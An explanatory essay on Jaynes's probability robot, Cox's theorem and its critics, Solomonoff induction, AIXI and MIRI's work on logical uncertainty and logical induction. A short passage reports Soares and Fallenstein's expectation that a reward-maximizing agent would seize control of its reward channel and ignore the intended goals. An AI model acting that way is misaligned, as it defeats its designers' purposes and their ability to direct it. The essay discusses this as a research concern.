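# E. T. Jaynes's reasoning robot and its limits as a model of rational AI: logical uncertainty and embedded agency

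## Jaynes's robot: how it reasons and what it takes for granted

The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes taught probability theory by designing an imaginary robot. Its user gives it statements to accept as true, and the robot assigns any other statement a number for how plausible it is given those statements. Jaynes argued that a few modest conditions on these numbers force the robot to follow the ordinary rules of probability. He therefore regarded the rules as an extension of logic that applies to any question where information is incomplete, not just to dice and coins. Some artificial intelligence researchers later used the robot as a standard for how machines should reason, while others used it to show what such a standard leaves out.

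Jaynes, a professor at Washington University in St. Louis who died in 1998, was best known for the principle of maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the most uncertain probability distribution that fits what one knows. Drafts of his textbook, including *Probability Theory* (1996), circulated online in the 1990s and achieved "cult status", according to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004). Cambridge University Press published the book in 2003, edited by his former student G. Larry Bretthorst.

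### Why a robot, and what he asked of it

*Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 2003) opens with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night, sees a jewelry store with a broken window, and watches a masked man crawl out through the window with a bag of jewelry. The policeman decides at once that the man is a thief. He can't deduce this from what he saw, because the man might own the store and be on his way home from a masquerade party, and a passing truck might have thrown a stone through the window. Still, the conclusion is almost as convincing as a proof, and Jaynes wanted to know why.

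Jaynes asked how to build a machine that would do useful plausible reasoning on clearly stated principles. He set aside the question of how human brains work, because he thought it was full of "grotesque misunderstandings" and because his subject was how one ought to reason. He accepted a principle if a rational person, on discovering that they had violated it, would wish to revise their thinking.

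Five conditions define the robot. Jaynes calls them desiderata rather than axioms, because they state goals and do not claim that anything is true.

- (I) The robot represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
- (II) Its reasoning agrees in direction with common sense. If news makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A where it was, for example, the news cannot make "A and B" less plausible.
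- (IIIa) If the robot can reason its way to a conclusion by several routes, every route gives the same result.
- (IIIb) It uses all the evidence it has that bears on the question.
- (IIIc) If it knows the same in two problems, apart from how someone has labelled the propositions, it assigns the same plausibilities in both.

Jaynes thought that engineering practically forced the first condition, though it may look like the largest assumption of the five. He reasoned that a robot's brain works by some physical process, so it has to represent each plausibility as a voltage, a pulse length or a binary number.

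### From consistency to the rules of probability

The derivation fills the second chapter of *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1995), and Jaynes had that chapter in near-final form before he died. A|C denotes the plausibility of A given C, and AB means "A and B are both true". The problem is to determine how AB|C should depend on the plausibilities of its parts.

It cannot depend on A|C and B|C alone. It is quite plausible that the next person one meets has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the same person has a brown right eye, but the two together are very implausible. Blue eyes and black hair, each about as plausible, go together well enough. The robot has to take the parts in order: decide whether B is true, and then, having accepted B, decide whether A is true. So there must be some function F for which

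(AB|C) = F[(B|C), (A|BC)]

and by condition (II) F must be continuous and must rise as either of its inputs rises.

Condition (IIIa) begins to bite with three propositions. The robot can work out the plausibility of ABC, given D, by treating BC as one proposition and then adding A, or by treating AB as one proposition and putting it together with C. Let x stand for C|D, y for B|CD and z for A|BCD. The two routes agree only if

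F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is the associativity equation, which Jaynes traces to Niels Henrik Abel in 1826. Ordinary multiplication satisfies it, since (xy)z = x(yz). Given the conditions on F, multiplication is the only solution up to a change of scale, meaning that there is always a continuous function w, steadily rising or steadily falling, such that w(F(x, y)) = w(x)w(y). The book follows the physicist R. T. Cox's proof, and the result is called Cox's theorem, though mathematicians dispute exactly what it has to assume.

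Jaynes then derives the values of w for certainty and impossibility. Suppose A is certain given C. Then AB is true exactly when B is, so w(B|C) = w(A|C)w(B|C) however plausible B is, and certainty must have the value 1. The same argument for an impossible A leaves two possible values, zero and infinity. Jaynes chooses zero by convention, since taking reciprocals turns one system into the other.

Negation gets similar treatment. The plausibility of not-A must be some falling function of the plausibility of A, and consistency with the product rule leaves only one form for it, again up to scale. On the most convenient scale, p, the rules are

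p(AB|C) = p(B|C) × p(A|BC) (the product rule)

p(A|C) + p(not-A|C) = 1 (the sum rule)

and only at this point does he call the numbers probabilities. He compares the choice of p with the choice of the Kelvin scale for temperature, which physicists prefer because their laws take the simplest form in it.

Bayes's rule is the product rule rearranged. Since AB and BA are the same proposition, the product rule holds just as well with A and B exchanged. Set the two versions equal and divide by p(B|C):

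p(A|BC) = p(A|C) × p(B|AC) / p(B|C).

Bayes' theorem explains why the policeman suspects a masked man crawling out of a jeweller's window. Let A be the man's guilt, B his behaviour and C the policeman's background knowledge. Since p(B|AC) cannot exceed 1, seeing B can multiply the probability of A by a large factor only if B was very improbable beforehand, as it was here. If policemen met such men several times a night and all of them turned out to be innocent, p(B|C) would be higher and the same sight would be weak evidence of guilt. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, the rules turn into Aristotle's syllogisms, which is why Jaynes calls probability theory "extended logic". Some critics reject that phrase.

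### An urn of ten balls

The product and sum rules relate probabilities to one another but don't provide starting values. Condition (IIIc) provides them in one simple case. Suppose that exactly one of n possibilities is true and that the robot has the same information about each. If we swap the labels on any two, the robot faces a new problem with the same state of knowledge, so (IIIc) requires it to give those two the same probability. Since this holds for every pair, each probability must be 1/n. This result is called the principle of indifference.

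Jaynes applies it to an urn of ten balls of the same size and weight, numbered 1 to 10. Balls 4, 6 and 7 are black and the rest are white. Someone shakes the urn and draws a ball while blindfolded. Each ball has probability 1/10 of being drawn, so the probability of drawing a black ball is 3/10.

Suppose the person draws a second ball without putting the first one back. If the first was black, two of the remaining nine are black, so the chance that the second is also black is 2/9. By the product rule, the chance that both are black is 3/10 × 2/9 = 1/15.

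The robot can also start from the second draw. Not knowing the colour of the first ball, it adds the probabilities of the two ways of getting a black second ball: (3/10 × 2/9) + (7/10 × 3/9) = 3/10, the same as for the first draw. By condition (IIIa), the probability of two blacks must still be 1/15, so the probability that the first ball was black, given that the second was, must be (1/15) ÷ (3/10) = 2/9. Learning that the second ball is black therefore lowers the probability of black for the first from 3/10 to 2/9, just as learning that the first is black lowers it for the second.

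The second draw cannot affect the first, but it gives the robot new information. One of the three black balls was still in the urn for the second draw, so the first ball was one of the other nine, only two of which are black. Jaynes proves the symmetry for urns of any size and takes it as evidence against interpreting a probability as a partial physical cause. He names a statistical mechanics textbook that states as an axiom that present probabilities can depend only on earlier events. An urn with one red and one white ball refutes this, because a red second ball makes a red first ball impossible. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes gives a more everyday example. He infers clouds from the sound of raindrops on the window, though the sound does not cause the clouds.

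The robot's rules can still give the right answer when intuition fails. In one of Jaynes's examples, three balls are drawn without replacement from four, two of which are red. The chance that the first is red is 1/2, and it falls to 1/3 if the robot learns that the second is red. Jaynes reports that most people expect the chance to fall below 1/3 if the robot learns only that at least one of the later two is red, but it falls only to 2/5. The calculation uses the probability of at least one later red, which Jaynes works out in three different ways, getting 5/6 each time. He offers this agreement as an example of what "consistency" means in practice.

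### What the robot does not have to find

The robot reasons about propositions that somebody else supplies. Each must have an unambiguous meaning and be definitely true or false, even if nobody can find out which. "Beethoven and Berlioz never met" qualifies, but a judgement about which of them wrote better music does not. The robot also does not think up its own hypotheses. When a critic complained about this limitation of Bayesian methods, Jaynes replied that it was like faulting a computer "because it will not push its own button". The reply is fair as a defence of a tool, but it also means that the robot's conclusions are only as good as the list of hypotheses it is given. Jaynes grants that some scientific problems never get far enough for anyone to draw up such a list.

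The robot's background information also comes from outside. Every probability is conditional on this information, which includes whatever the robot has learned since it was built. Turning it into numbers is easy for a problem about drawing from an urn. Jaynes calls the general problem open-ended, since there is no limit to how complicated the information can be.

Jaynes also assumes that the robot can deduce without effort. He writes in the preface that where deductive reasoning can solve a problem, "probability theory is not needed for it". The assumption also appears in what he calls the "most primitive axiom" of plausible reasoning, which says that two propositions are equally plausible if they have the same truth value, meaning that one is true if and only if the other is. He acknowledges that this equivalence sometimes emerges "only after immense mathematical labor", but says that this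 makes no difference from the standpoint of logic. His derivation relies on the axiom only for equivalences that anyone can check at a glance, such as that of (AB)C and A(BC). The axiom as he states it has no such limit, though his wording leaves it unclear whether it applies to the robot before anyone has worked out the equivalence.

Even without hard theorems, the number of statements the robot can reason about grows quickly with the number of propositions. Four propositions yield 65,536 logically distinct compound statements, and five yield more than four billion. Once the robot's information fixes the probabilities of the basic combinations (16 for four propositions, 32 for five), the rules determine the probability of every compound statement. Jaynes remarks that real applications seldom need more than a small part of these probabilities.

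Jaynes recognizes that calculations can become unmanageable. Suppose that someone drawing balls from an urn puts each one back. The ball now lies near the top and is more likely to be drawn again, and condition (IIIb) requires the robot to use that fact. But how much more likely depends on the shape of the urn, the friction between the balls and the way the hand reaches in, and Jaynes doubts that the world's best scientists, with all its computers, could work it out. People instead shake the urn and declare the earlier draws irrelevant. This is called "randomization", which he defines as "deliberately throwing away relevant information" that has become too complicated to handle. He estimates that if each draw shifts the chances for the next by one hundredth, the shortcut is reasonably safe for fewer than about a hundred draws. He regards this as approximation, a craft on a different level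 from basic principle. The desiderata do not cover when or how a reasoner short of time should use it.

The robot also has no need to model itself. The urn, the burglar and the rain are outside it, and its workings do not affect them. In the chapters that set up the rules, the robot never has to assign a probability to its own next answer, though a late chapter does distinguish an "outer" from an "inner" robot.

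### Gödel, finite sets and choice

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Jaynes did not see this as a problem for his rules. He claimed to have proved only that any rival rules that also use real numbers must break one of the desiderata, not that his own rules were consistent. He also argued that the rules can test whether a set of premises is consistent. Probabilities conditional on contradictory premises do not exist, so a program that calculates probabilities from the premises will crash if they contain a hidden contradiction. If it prints valid numbers, the premises are consistent. He added that this does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the test appeals to principles from outside the premises.

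The test is sound where the program can check every case, as it can in principle with finitely many true-or-false propositions. If the premises cover infinitely many cases, a program that searches them may neither crash nor finish. Jaynes generally avoids such cases. He proved his theorems only for finite sets of propositions, and he allows an infinite set only as the limit of finite ones, with the limiting process specified. Otherwise, he warns, the probability that a whole number is even can come out as anything between 0 and 1, depending on the order in which one takes the numbers. Jaynes thought that statements a system of axioms cannot decide merely call for inference where there is too little information for deduction, which is the kind of work he designed the robot to do.

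So far the robot has beliefs but makes no choices. A person who hears a statement judges whether it is plausible, but also whether it is welcome, important, amusing or morally right. The robot, as Jaynes describes it, judges only plausibility. Jaynes introduces choice in chapters 13 and 14, on decision theory, by adding a loss function, which specifies how bad each possible decision would be in each possible state of the world. The loss function also comes from outside the rules of inference.

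Jaynes did not present any of this as final. He says that a reader who sees no resemblance between the robot's reasoning and their own is free to reject it and design another. He likened his models of common sense to the theories of physics, each of which reproduces a few features of one piece of the world, and he expected that any model possible at the time "will be replaced by more complete ones in the future". He did not know whether that process has a natural end.

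## The case for the robot as the standard for a machine mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on artificial intelligence, read Jaynes's textbook as a lesson in how to design a mind. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalls that in 2001 he was still collecting techniques. He saw Bayes's rule as "a really neat tool" that worked in a surprising number of cases, and he did not think that intelligence had mathematical laws.

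The textbook changed Yudkowsky's mind. He was struck by how Jaynes checked one method against another and, when other people had reached a different answer, found the step where they went wrong. Yudkowsky came to see the rules of probability as laws, "inviolable on pain of paradox". A designer might have to approximate them because exact calculation required too much computing power, but even a necessary approximation would be "less than optimal".

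Yudkowsky then held his own work to this standard. The people he had argued with about making AI friendly to humans each had a different plan. He decided that "I don't see why this would fail" expressed only the speaker's ignorance, and that his own designs had no better support, so he threw them out. After that, he accepted a design only if he understood the problem well enough to see that he "could not do it in any other way".

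Cox's theorem has roughly that form, since it leaves only one set of rules for degrees of belief. Jaynes had no such theorem about friendly machines, so Yudkowsky took from him a standard of rigour. Yudkowsky also thought the theory was unfinished. He began studying probability and decision theory to extend them to "reflectivity and self-modification", that is, to machines that reason about their own reasoning and rewrite their own programs.

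### Blueprint, yardstick or limit

Calling the robot the standard for a machine mind could mean that it is a blueprint, and that engineers should build a machine that stores a plausibility for each proposition and updates it by the product and sum rules. It could also mean that the robot is a yardstick, and that we judge a machine's beliefs by how far they fall short of the ones the rules would give, however the machine works inside. Or it could mean that the robot is a limit that real designs approach as their algorithms improve and their computing power grows.

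Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A machine with no explicit probabilities may do well by the robot's standard, and a design that does well today may be unable to reach the ideal however much computing power it gets.

Yudkowsky's remark about approximation commits him to using the robot as a yardstick. It gives little support to using it as a blueprint, because he takes for granted that designers may have to approximate. He also wrote of seeing "Bayes-structure" in cognition, meaning that any process that reliably reaches true beliefs must somewhere be doing something like Bayesian updating. That is closer to the claim about a limit. An approximation is "less than optimal" compared with what an unlimited reasoner would achieve, but it may still be the best choice for a machine that has to answer by a deadline.

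Yudkowsky (2005), in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, shows how to make this standard numerical. A light flashes red, blue or green, and a player divides a dollar of play money among the colours. Suppose the experimenter pays out whatever the player put on the winning colour, and red comes up six times in ten, blue and green twice each. A player who splits the dollar 60, 20 and 20 to match those frequencies earns 44 cents a round on average, while one who puts it all on red earns 60, so this payment rule rewards exaggerated confidence.

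Yudkowsky wants a rule under which honest probabilities earn the most. He adds that two flashes must earn the same total whether the experimenter scores them one at a time or as a single joint prediction. If the player gives green 60% on the first flash and then gives blue 25% on the second, the joint prediction is 15%, so

Score(0.60 × 0.25) = Score(0.60) + Score(0.25)

and the same must hold for any other pair. Logarithms turn products into sums, and the only rule that fits is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, apart from the choice of base. The argument resembles Jaynes's derivation of the product rule.

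If the colours come up 25%, 50% and 25% of the time, a player who knows this scores −1.5 bits a flash on average. A player who gives each colour a probability of one third scores about −1.58. We can measure that shortfall without knowing how the player thinks.

The evidence that the Singularity Institute shared this outlook in its first decade is mostly Yudkowsky's own testimony, and he warns that his memory for the order of events is poor. He isn't sure whether he read Jaynes before or after he realised that his earlier work was misguided. *Technical Explanation* cites Jaynes, but its theses are about human rationality and the philosophy of science, and Yudkowsky admits that not all Bayesians accept them. In the 2000s, the standard is more safely attributed to one founder than to the institute, which later made a version of it policy in its 2014 research agenda.

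### Is the theorem true?

The argument that machines should follow the rules of probability depends on Cox's theorem. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), the Cornell computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in the proof. The proof needs F, the function that combines plausibilities, to satisfy the associativity equation for all values of x, y and z. Jaynes's comparison of two routes establishes this only for values that some actual propositions have, and a finite problem has only finitely many of those. Halpern names Jaynes among the writers who did not check this step.

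He then constructed a counterexample, a reasoner whose world has twelve possible states in four groups of three, weighted so that the same fractions recur from group to group. Its beliefs are ordinary probabilities except for a tiny adjustment, δ, in the fourth group.

- In the first group, F must combine 3/5 and 5/11 into 3/11.
- In the second, it must combine 5/11 and 11/19 into 5/19.
- In the third, it must combine 3/11 and 11/19 into 3/19.
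- In the fourth, it must combine 3/5 and 5/19 into (3 − δ)/19.

Combining the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives 3/19 if the first pair is combined first, but (3 − δ)/19 if the last pair is. The associativity equation therefore fails, and no change of scale can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet the reasoner meets the usual assumptions that the plausibility of not-A is one minus that of A and that the combining function F is smooth and increasing.

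This is especially awkward for Jaynes because he insisted on starting from finite sets. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) contrasts that policy with Halpern's result and adds that no existing proof covers both a roll of two dice and the infinite spaces of functions that some Bayesian statisticians use.

Jeff Paris had closed the gap in 1994 by assuming that the available triples of plausibilities come arbitrarily close to any three values. No finite set of propositions can satisfy this assumption if the reasoner's information is fixed, and Halpern thought it unnatural. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, replied that a logic good for only one problem is of little value, and that even one proposition can take a continuum of plausibilities as the information changes. For example, if we know only that a point lies somewhere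 on the perimeter of a right triangle, it is more plausible that the point lies on the vertical side the taller the triangle is relative to its width.

Halpern had already partly addressed this in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (1999). He proved a version of the theorem for one belief function that covers a large family of finite problems, and said that this reading seemed consistent with Jaynes's philosophy. He also withdrew his charge that Cox had overlooked the gap, since Cox had openly assumed the equation for all values. Halpern thought this assumption made the theorem less convincing, and he still objected that every version he knew ruled out beliefs that come in only finitely many grades.

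Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, tried a different route that does without the density assumption, the function F and even the assumption that plausibilities are real numbers. He asks only that plausible reasoning preserve four features of ordinary logic:

- Logically equivalent statements are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of statements that don't mention it.
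- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
- If, given what is known, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these he proves that the plausibility of A given X must correspond to the fraction of the ways of assigning true or false to statements, consistent with X, that make A true. If we know only that a die has landed on an odd number, three cases remain, and "1 or 2" is true in one of them, so its probability is 1/3.

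Van Horn's theorem holds for finite problems, the kind Halpern's objection was about, but it excludes Halpern's reasoner partly by definition. Van Horn requires one plausibility function for all problems, with everything the reasoner knows stated in the premise X. Halpern's reasoner has its own weights, which appear in no premise. Anyone who wants a general logic will probably accept Van Horn's requirement, but someone building a machine for one narrow job has less reason to.

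### Statements about everything

Van Horn's title refers to propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but does not represent their internal structure. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, thinks Jaynes and his followers forgot how limited propositional logic is. Mathematicians usually use "logic" to mean predicate logic, which has variables and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is some", and so can express relationships among objects. Chapman argues in *Probability theory does not extend logic* that probability theory extends only propositional logic and therefore cannot be a complete theory of rationality. He says this objection would hold even with unlimited computation.

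Chapman gives the example of the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests make it 99% probable that Arthur fathered an animal called Edward and 99% probable that Harold did, and there is a 1% chance that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. This should change our belief in the generalization, but Chapman says that reasoning from particular cases to general statements is outside the scope of probability theory. He adds that no one has a general theory in which probabilities and quantifiers can be combined freely.

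Van Horn's reply, *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?* (2017), concedes the central point, that probability theory does not extend predicate logic. He had thought this too obvious to mention, and says that Jaynes, who was not versed in mathematical logic, failed to identify which logic he was extending. Van Horn would use predicate logic to build models of the world and to reason about their properties. A reader on his site, Bayesium Analytics, thought a worse weakness was the assumption that a single number can represent a belief, since some rival theories use two. Van Horn answered that his 2017 theorem derives the single number and does not assume it. The theorem does assume classical logic, though, so it won't persuade someone who rejects that.

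Chapman's example is weaker than his argument. If the three probabilities rest on the same evidence, the ordinary rules give at least a 97% chance that Edward has two different fathers, and so at most a 3% chance that every vertebrate has exactly one father. The robot needs only to recognize that the particular case contradicts the generalization. If the list of animals is finite, the robot can treat "every" as a long "and" and "some" as a long "or".

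Problems start when the list is infinite. Suppose the robot treats every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. The probability that all of n ravens are black is then 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. The claim that all of an infinite number of ravens are black therefore has probability zero, and observing any finite number of black ravens leaves it at zero. A machine meant to do mathematics or discover laws of nature needs to handle such claims.

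### A prior from Solomonoff, actions from Hutter

Starting probabilities are a problem even for finite cases. Van Horn's counting rule gives equal weight to every truth assignment, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected that rule because a reasoner who follows it never learns. However many black ravens the reasoner has seen, it gives the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black. Van Horn responds by adding to the premise, for example with statements that tie each raven's colour to a hidden proportion. That works for Jaynes's robot, which has a user to write the premise, but a machine mind working alone would have no user to do this.

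In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would serve for any problem. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe the set-up: an environment sends one bit at a time, the reasoner has to predict what follows, and the hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could produce. Simple ones get more weight. If x is the string of bits so far, then

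M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum leaves out any program that merely adds unused bits to another.) M(x) is the chance that a universal computer, fed coin flips for a program, will print something that starts with x. To predict, the reasoner uses the product rule: the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x with a 1 added.

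Solomonoff induction does very well by Yudkowsky's measure. If a k-bit program generates the sequence, it alone contributes 2^(−k) to M(x), so the reasoner's total score never falls below −k bits, however many predictions it makes. This guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses. The exact weights depend on the choice of universal computer. No real machine can calculate M, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print x.

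Solomonoff's reasoner only predicts. Marcus Hutter added choice in 2000 with AIXI, an ideal agent that acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. Write h for the history so far, a for an action, and e for the observation and reward r that follow it. The value of a history is

V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + V(hae)]

with V set to zero at the end of the planning period. The term ξ(e | h, a) is Solomonoff's prediction, with programs that take the agent's actions as input. For each action AIXI averages over everything that might happen next, counts the reward together with the value of the history that would result, and picks the action with the highest total.

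The reward comes from outside the agent, as the loss function does for Jaynes's robot. Shane Legg and Hutter turned the set-up into a "universal measure of intelligence", which scores any agent by the reward it can collect across environments. Soares and Fallenstein call this measure insightful, but they would not want to build the agents that score highest on it. They expect such an agent to seize control of its reward channel and ignore what the rewards were meant to encourage. AIXI also acts on its world from outside. It would be a bad design to build, though it may be a useful standard for measuring other agents.

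### Why study a machine that nobody can build?

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote their agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. They argue that confidence in a powerful system requires knowing exactly what problem it is meant to solve and why that system should solve it. Researchers can't address the second question until there is a system, but they can start on the first immediately and ignore the limits of real computers. MIRI's researchers often say that if you could not write the program even with unlimited computing power, you do not yet understand the problem.

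Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe, writing about a supposed chess-playing automaton called the Mechanical Turk, argued that no mere mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that a calculating machine can work because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every line of moves and replies to the end of the game, then works backwards to the best move. Nobody can search the full tree, but programmers who understand this ideal can say what a practical shortcut approximates. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify trust in a chess heuristic without that understanding.

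They apply the same reasoning to belief. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference might be able to ask a highly intelligent system to find better and better approximations to it. Someone without that theory could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have trouble saying what counts as success. The institute's published position thus treats the robot as a limit to approximate.

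Soares and Fallenstein grant that practice has often come before theory, and claim only that some theory should come first where mistakes can be fatal. But the analogy with chess has a weak point. Shannon's ideal player plays the same game as a real one but with unlimited time, so a better approximation to it plays better chess. A better approximation to Solomonoff's reasoner or to AIXI is an improvement only if a real machine faces the same problem, and Soares and Fallenstein did not think it does. They wanted new theory for agents that are part of the world they model, for decision-making, for reasoning with limited powers of deduction, and for reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself.

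## Reasoning without knowing every consequence: logical uncertainty and logical induction

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of reasoning with limited powers of deduction because the robot's rules leave no room for such limits. If A implies B, then "A and B" is true exactly when A is, so by the product rule

P(A) = P(AB) = P(B) × P(A|B) ≤ P(B).

If A implies B, a reasoner who follows the rules of probability must be at least as sure of B as of A. Every theorem of arithmetic must therefore be at least as probable as the axioms it follows from, even if nobody has found the proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

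Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth implied by 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be equally sure of both. If it is any other digit, a perfect Bayesian must assign the 7 a probability of zero. Someone who has not done the calculation and answers "10%" breaks the rules of probability either way, though no other answer seems sensible.

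An example from the discussion forum LessWrong combines logical uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about the world. Suppose we count a pile of pennies and are 99% sure that there are 53. Since 53 is prime, the rules of probability require us to be at least 99% sure that the number of pennies is prime, even if we have never checked whether 53 is prime. Checking 53 takes a few seconds, but the same requirement applies to numbers too large for any computer to check.

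Readers of Jaynes disagree about whether his desiderata require this. On a strict reading they do, because his axiom about propositions with the same truth value makes no exception for equivalences that nobody has noticed. On a lenient reading, the desiderata govern only how the robot uses what it knows, so it must treat two statements alike only once it has found that they are equivalent. Until then, it can be 99% sure that there are 53 pennies and 30% sure that the number of pennies is prime.

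The lenient reading is enough for Jaynes's derivation, which needs only obvious equivalences, but it gives no reason for the robot to assign a probability of 30% rather than 90%. On either reading, Jaynes's rules give no usable guidance on how far a machine should trust a calculation it hasn't done.

### Why more computing power does not help

With finitely many true-or-false propositions, a machine could satisfy the strict reading by checking every combination of truth values, but this method doesn't work for arithmetic. Suppose a program could print a probability for any sentence of arithmetic, with the probabilities coherent and every axiom assigned probability 1. Every provable sentence would then get 1 and every refutable sentence 0. We could sort all sentences into two groups, those with probabilities above 1/2 and the rest, and every provable sentence would be in the first group and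 every refutable sentence in the second.

No program can sort sentences like this if the axioms are consistent. We can use Gödel's technique for making a sentence refer to itself to write a sentence G that means "the program puts G in the low box". Arithmetic can verify the result of any computation that finishes. So if the program puts G in the low box, G is provable and belongs in the high box. If the program puts G in the high box, G is refutable and belongs in the low box.

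Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that a reasoner with coherent probabilities can still be uncertain about mathematical statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute. But it must be certain of every digit of pi, because the axioms settle them.

### Early attempts to relax the rules

The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. In 1967 L. J. Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking, and the philosopher Ian Hacking looked for weaker forms of coherence. One approach, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Hacking among others, enforces P(A) ≤ P(B) only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. They object that this leaves open the hard question of what to believe before the proof.

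In 1983, Daniel Garber connected logical omniscience with the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and they counted the explanation strongly in the theory's favour. But a Bayesian who is already certain of the anomaly can't raise the theory's probability by conditioning on it. Garber suggested that a solution to logical omniscience might help, because scientists had learned a logical fact, that the theory accounts for the anomaly.

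The philosopher David Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is zero. The person already knew the ring's area but had not noticed that the formula gives it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, the person's confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. This is an ordinary Bayesian update, but it requires assigning a probability below 1 to a fact that anyone could have deduced.

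Soares and Fallenstein published a report on logical uncertainty in 2015. Its abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, describes a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs, and states that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists".

By 2016 MIRI had two partial solutions to the problem of logical uncertainty. Its *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of an agent choosing between two methods of sorting a set of data. Running both would show which is faster, but the agent needs to choose before doing that. Its probabilities should be consistent with logical relationships, so those for "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" should never add up to more than 1. They should also match frequencies, giving about 10% to the claim that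 a distant digit of pi is a 7. The first solution, "inductive coherence", learns provable logical relationships even before it can prove them. The second learns frequencies by predicting the results of large computations from those of small ones.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, had shown how learning frequencies might work. They ask whether the number given by a tower of exponents more than seven trillion 3s high starts with a 1. Probably nobody will ever know, but the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which 1 comes first about 30.1% of the time, so 30.1% is a reasonable probability. Their algorithm looks for a simple class of sentences that includes the one in question. It then checks whether the sentences in any quickly computable part of that class are true at a noticeably different rate.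 If not, it uses the rate for the whole class.

Neither solution helped with the other problem, and the two seemed hard to combine. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Scott Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to get both properties at once.

### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction begins with an old argument for the rules of probability. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true, at a price equal to the probability it assigns to the statement. If its probabilities are incoherent, a bookie can find a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that makes the reasoner lose money whatever happens. But a bookie who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doesn't can also make a sure profit, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookie.

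Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the bookies, whom they call traders. Their set-up has four parts:

- **The market.** Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The price is its probability, and a share pays $1 if the sentence is true.
- **The deductive process.** A slow, reliable source publishes a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
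- **The traders.** A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy each day, specifying how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at any prices the market might post. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n².
- **The accounts.** On day n we value a trader's holdings, including cash, in every "world" that is still open. A world marks each sentence true or false, and it is open if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far.

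A trader exploits the market if the set of all these values, across every day and every world open on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A sequence of prices that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market prices a statement at $0.60 and its negation at $0.50. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.10. Exactly one of the two is true in every open world, so the trader owes $1.00 and keeps 10 cents. This profit doesn't depend on which statement is true, what either one means, or whether anyone ever settles the question. If the market offered these prices every day, the trader's gains would grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot keep offering them.

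### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can generate such prices for any deductive process. Their algorithm first lists the efficient traders. No general method can tell which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the time limit set by the polynomial. A program that has not produced a valid strategy by then makes no trade that day.

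Next the algorithm makes a copy of each trader k for every whole-dollar budget b, and scales down the copy's trades so that the copy can never lose more than b dollars in any open world. It then pools all the copies, with trader k's copies joining on day k, and multiplies each copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains would outweigh the pool's $2 maximum loss. So if the pool cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

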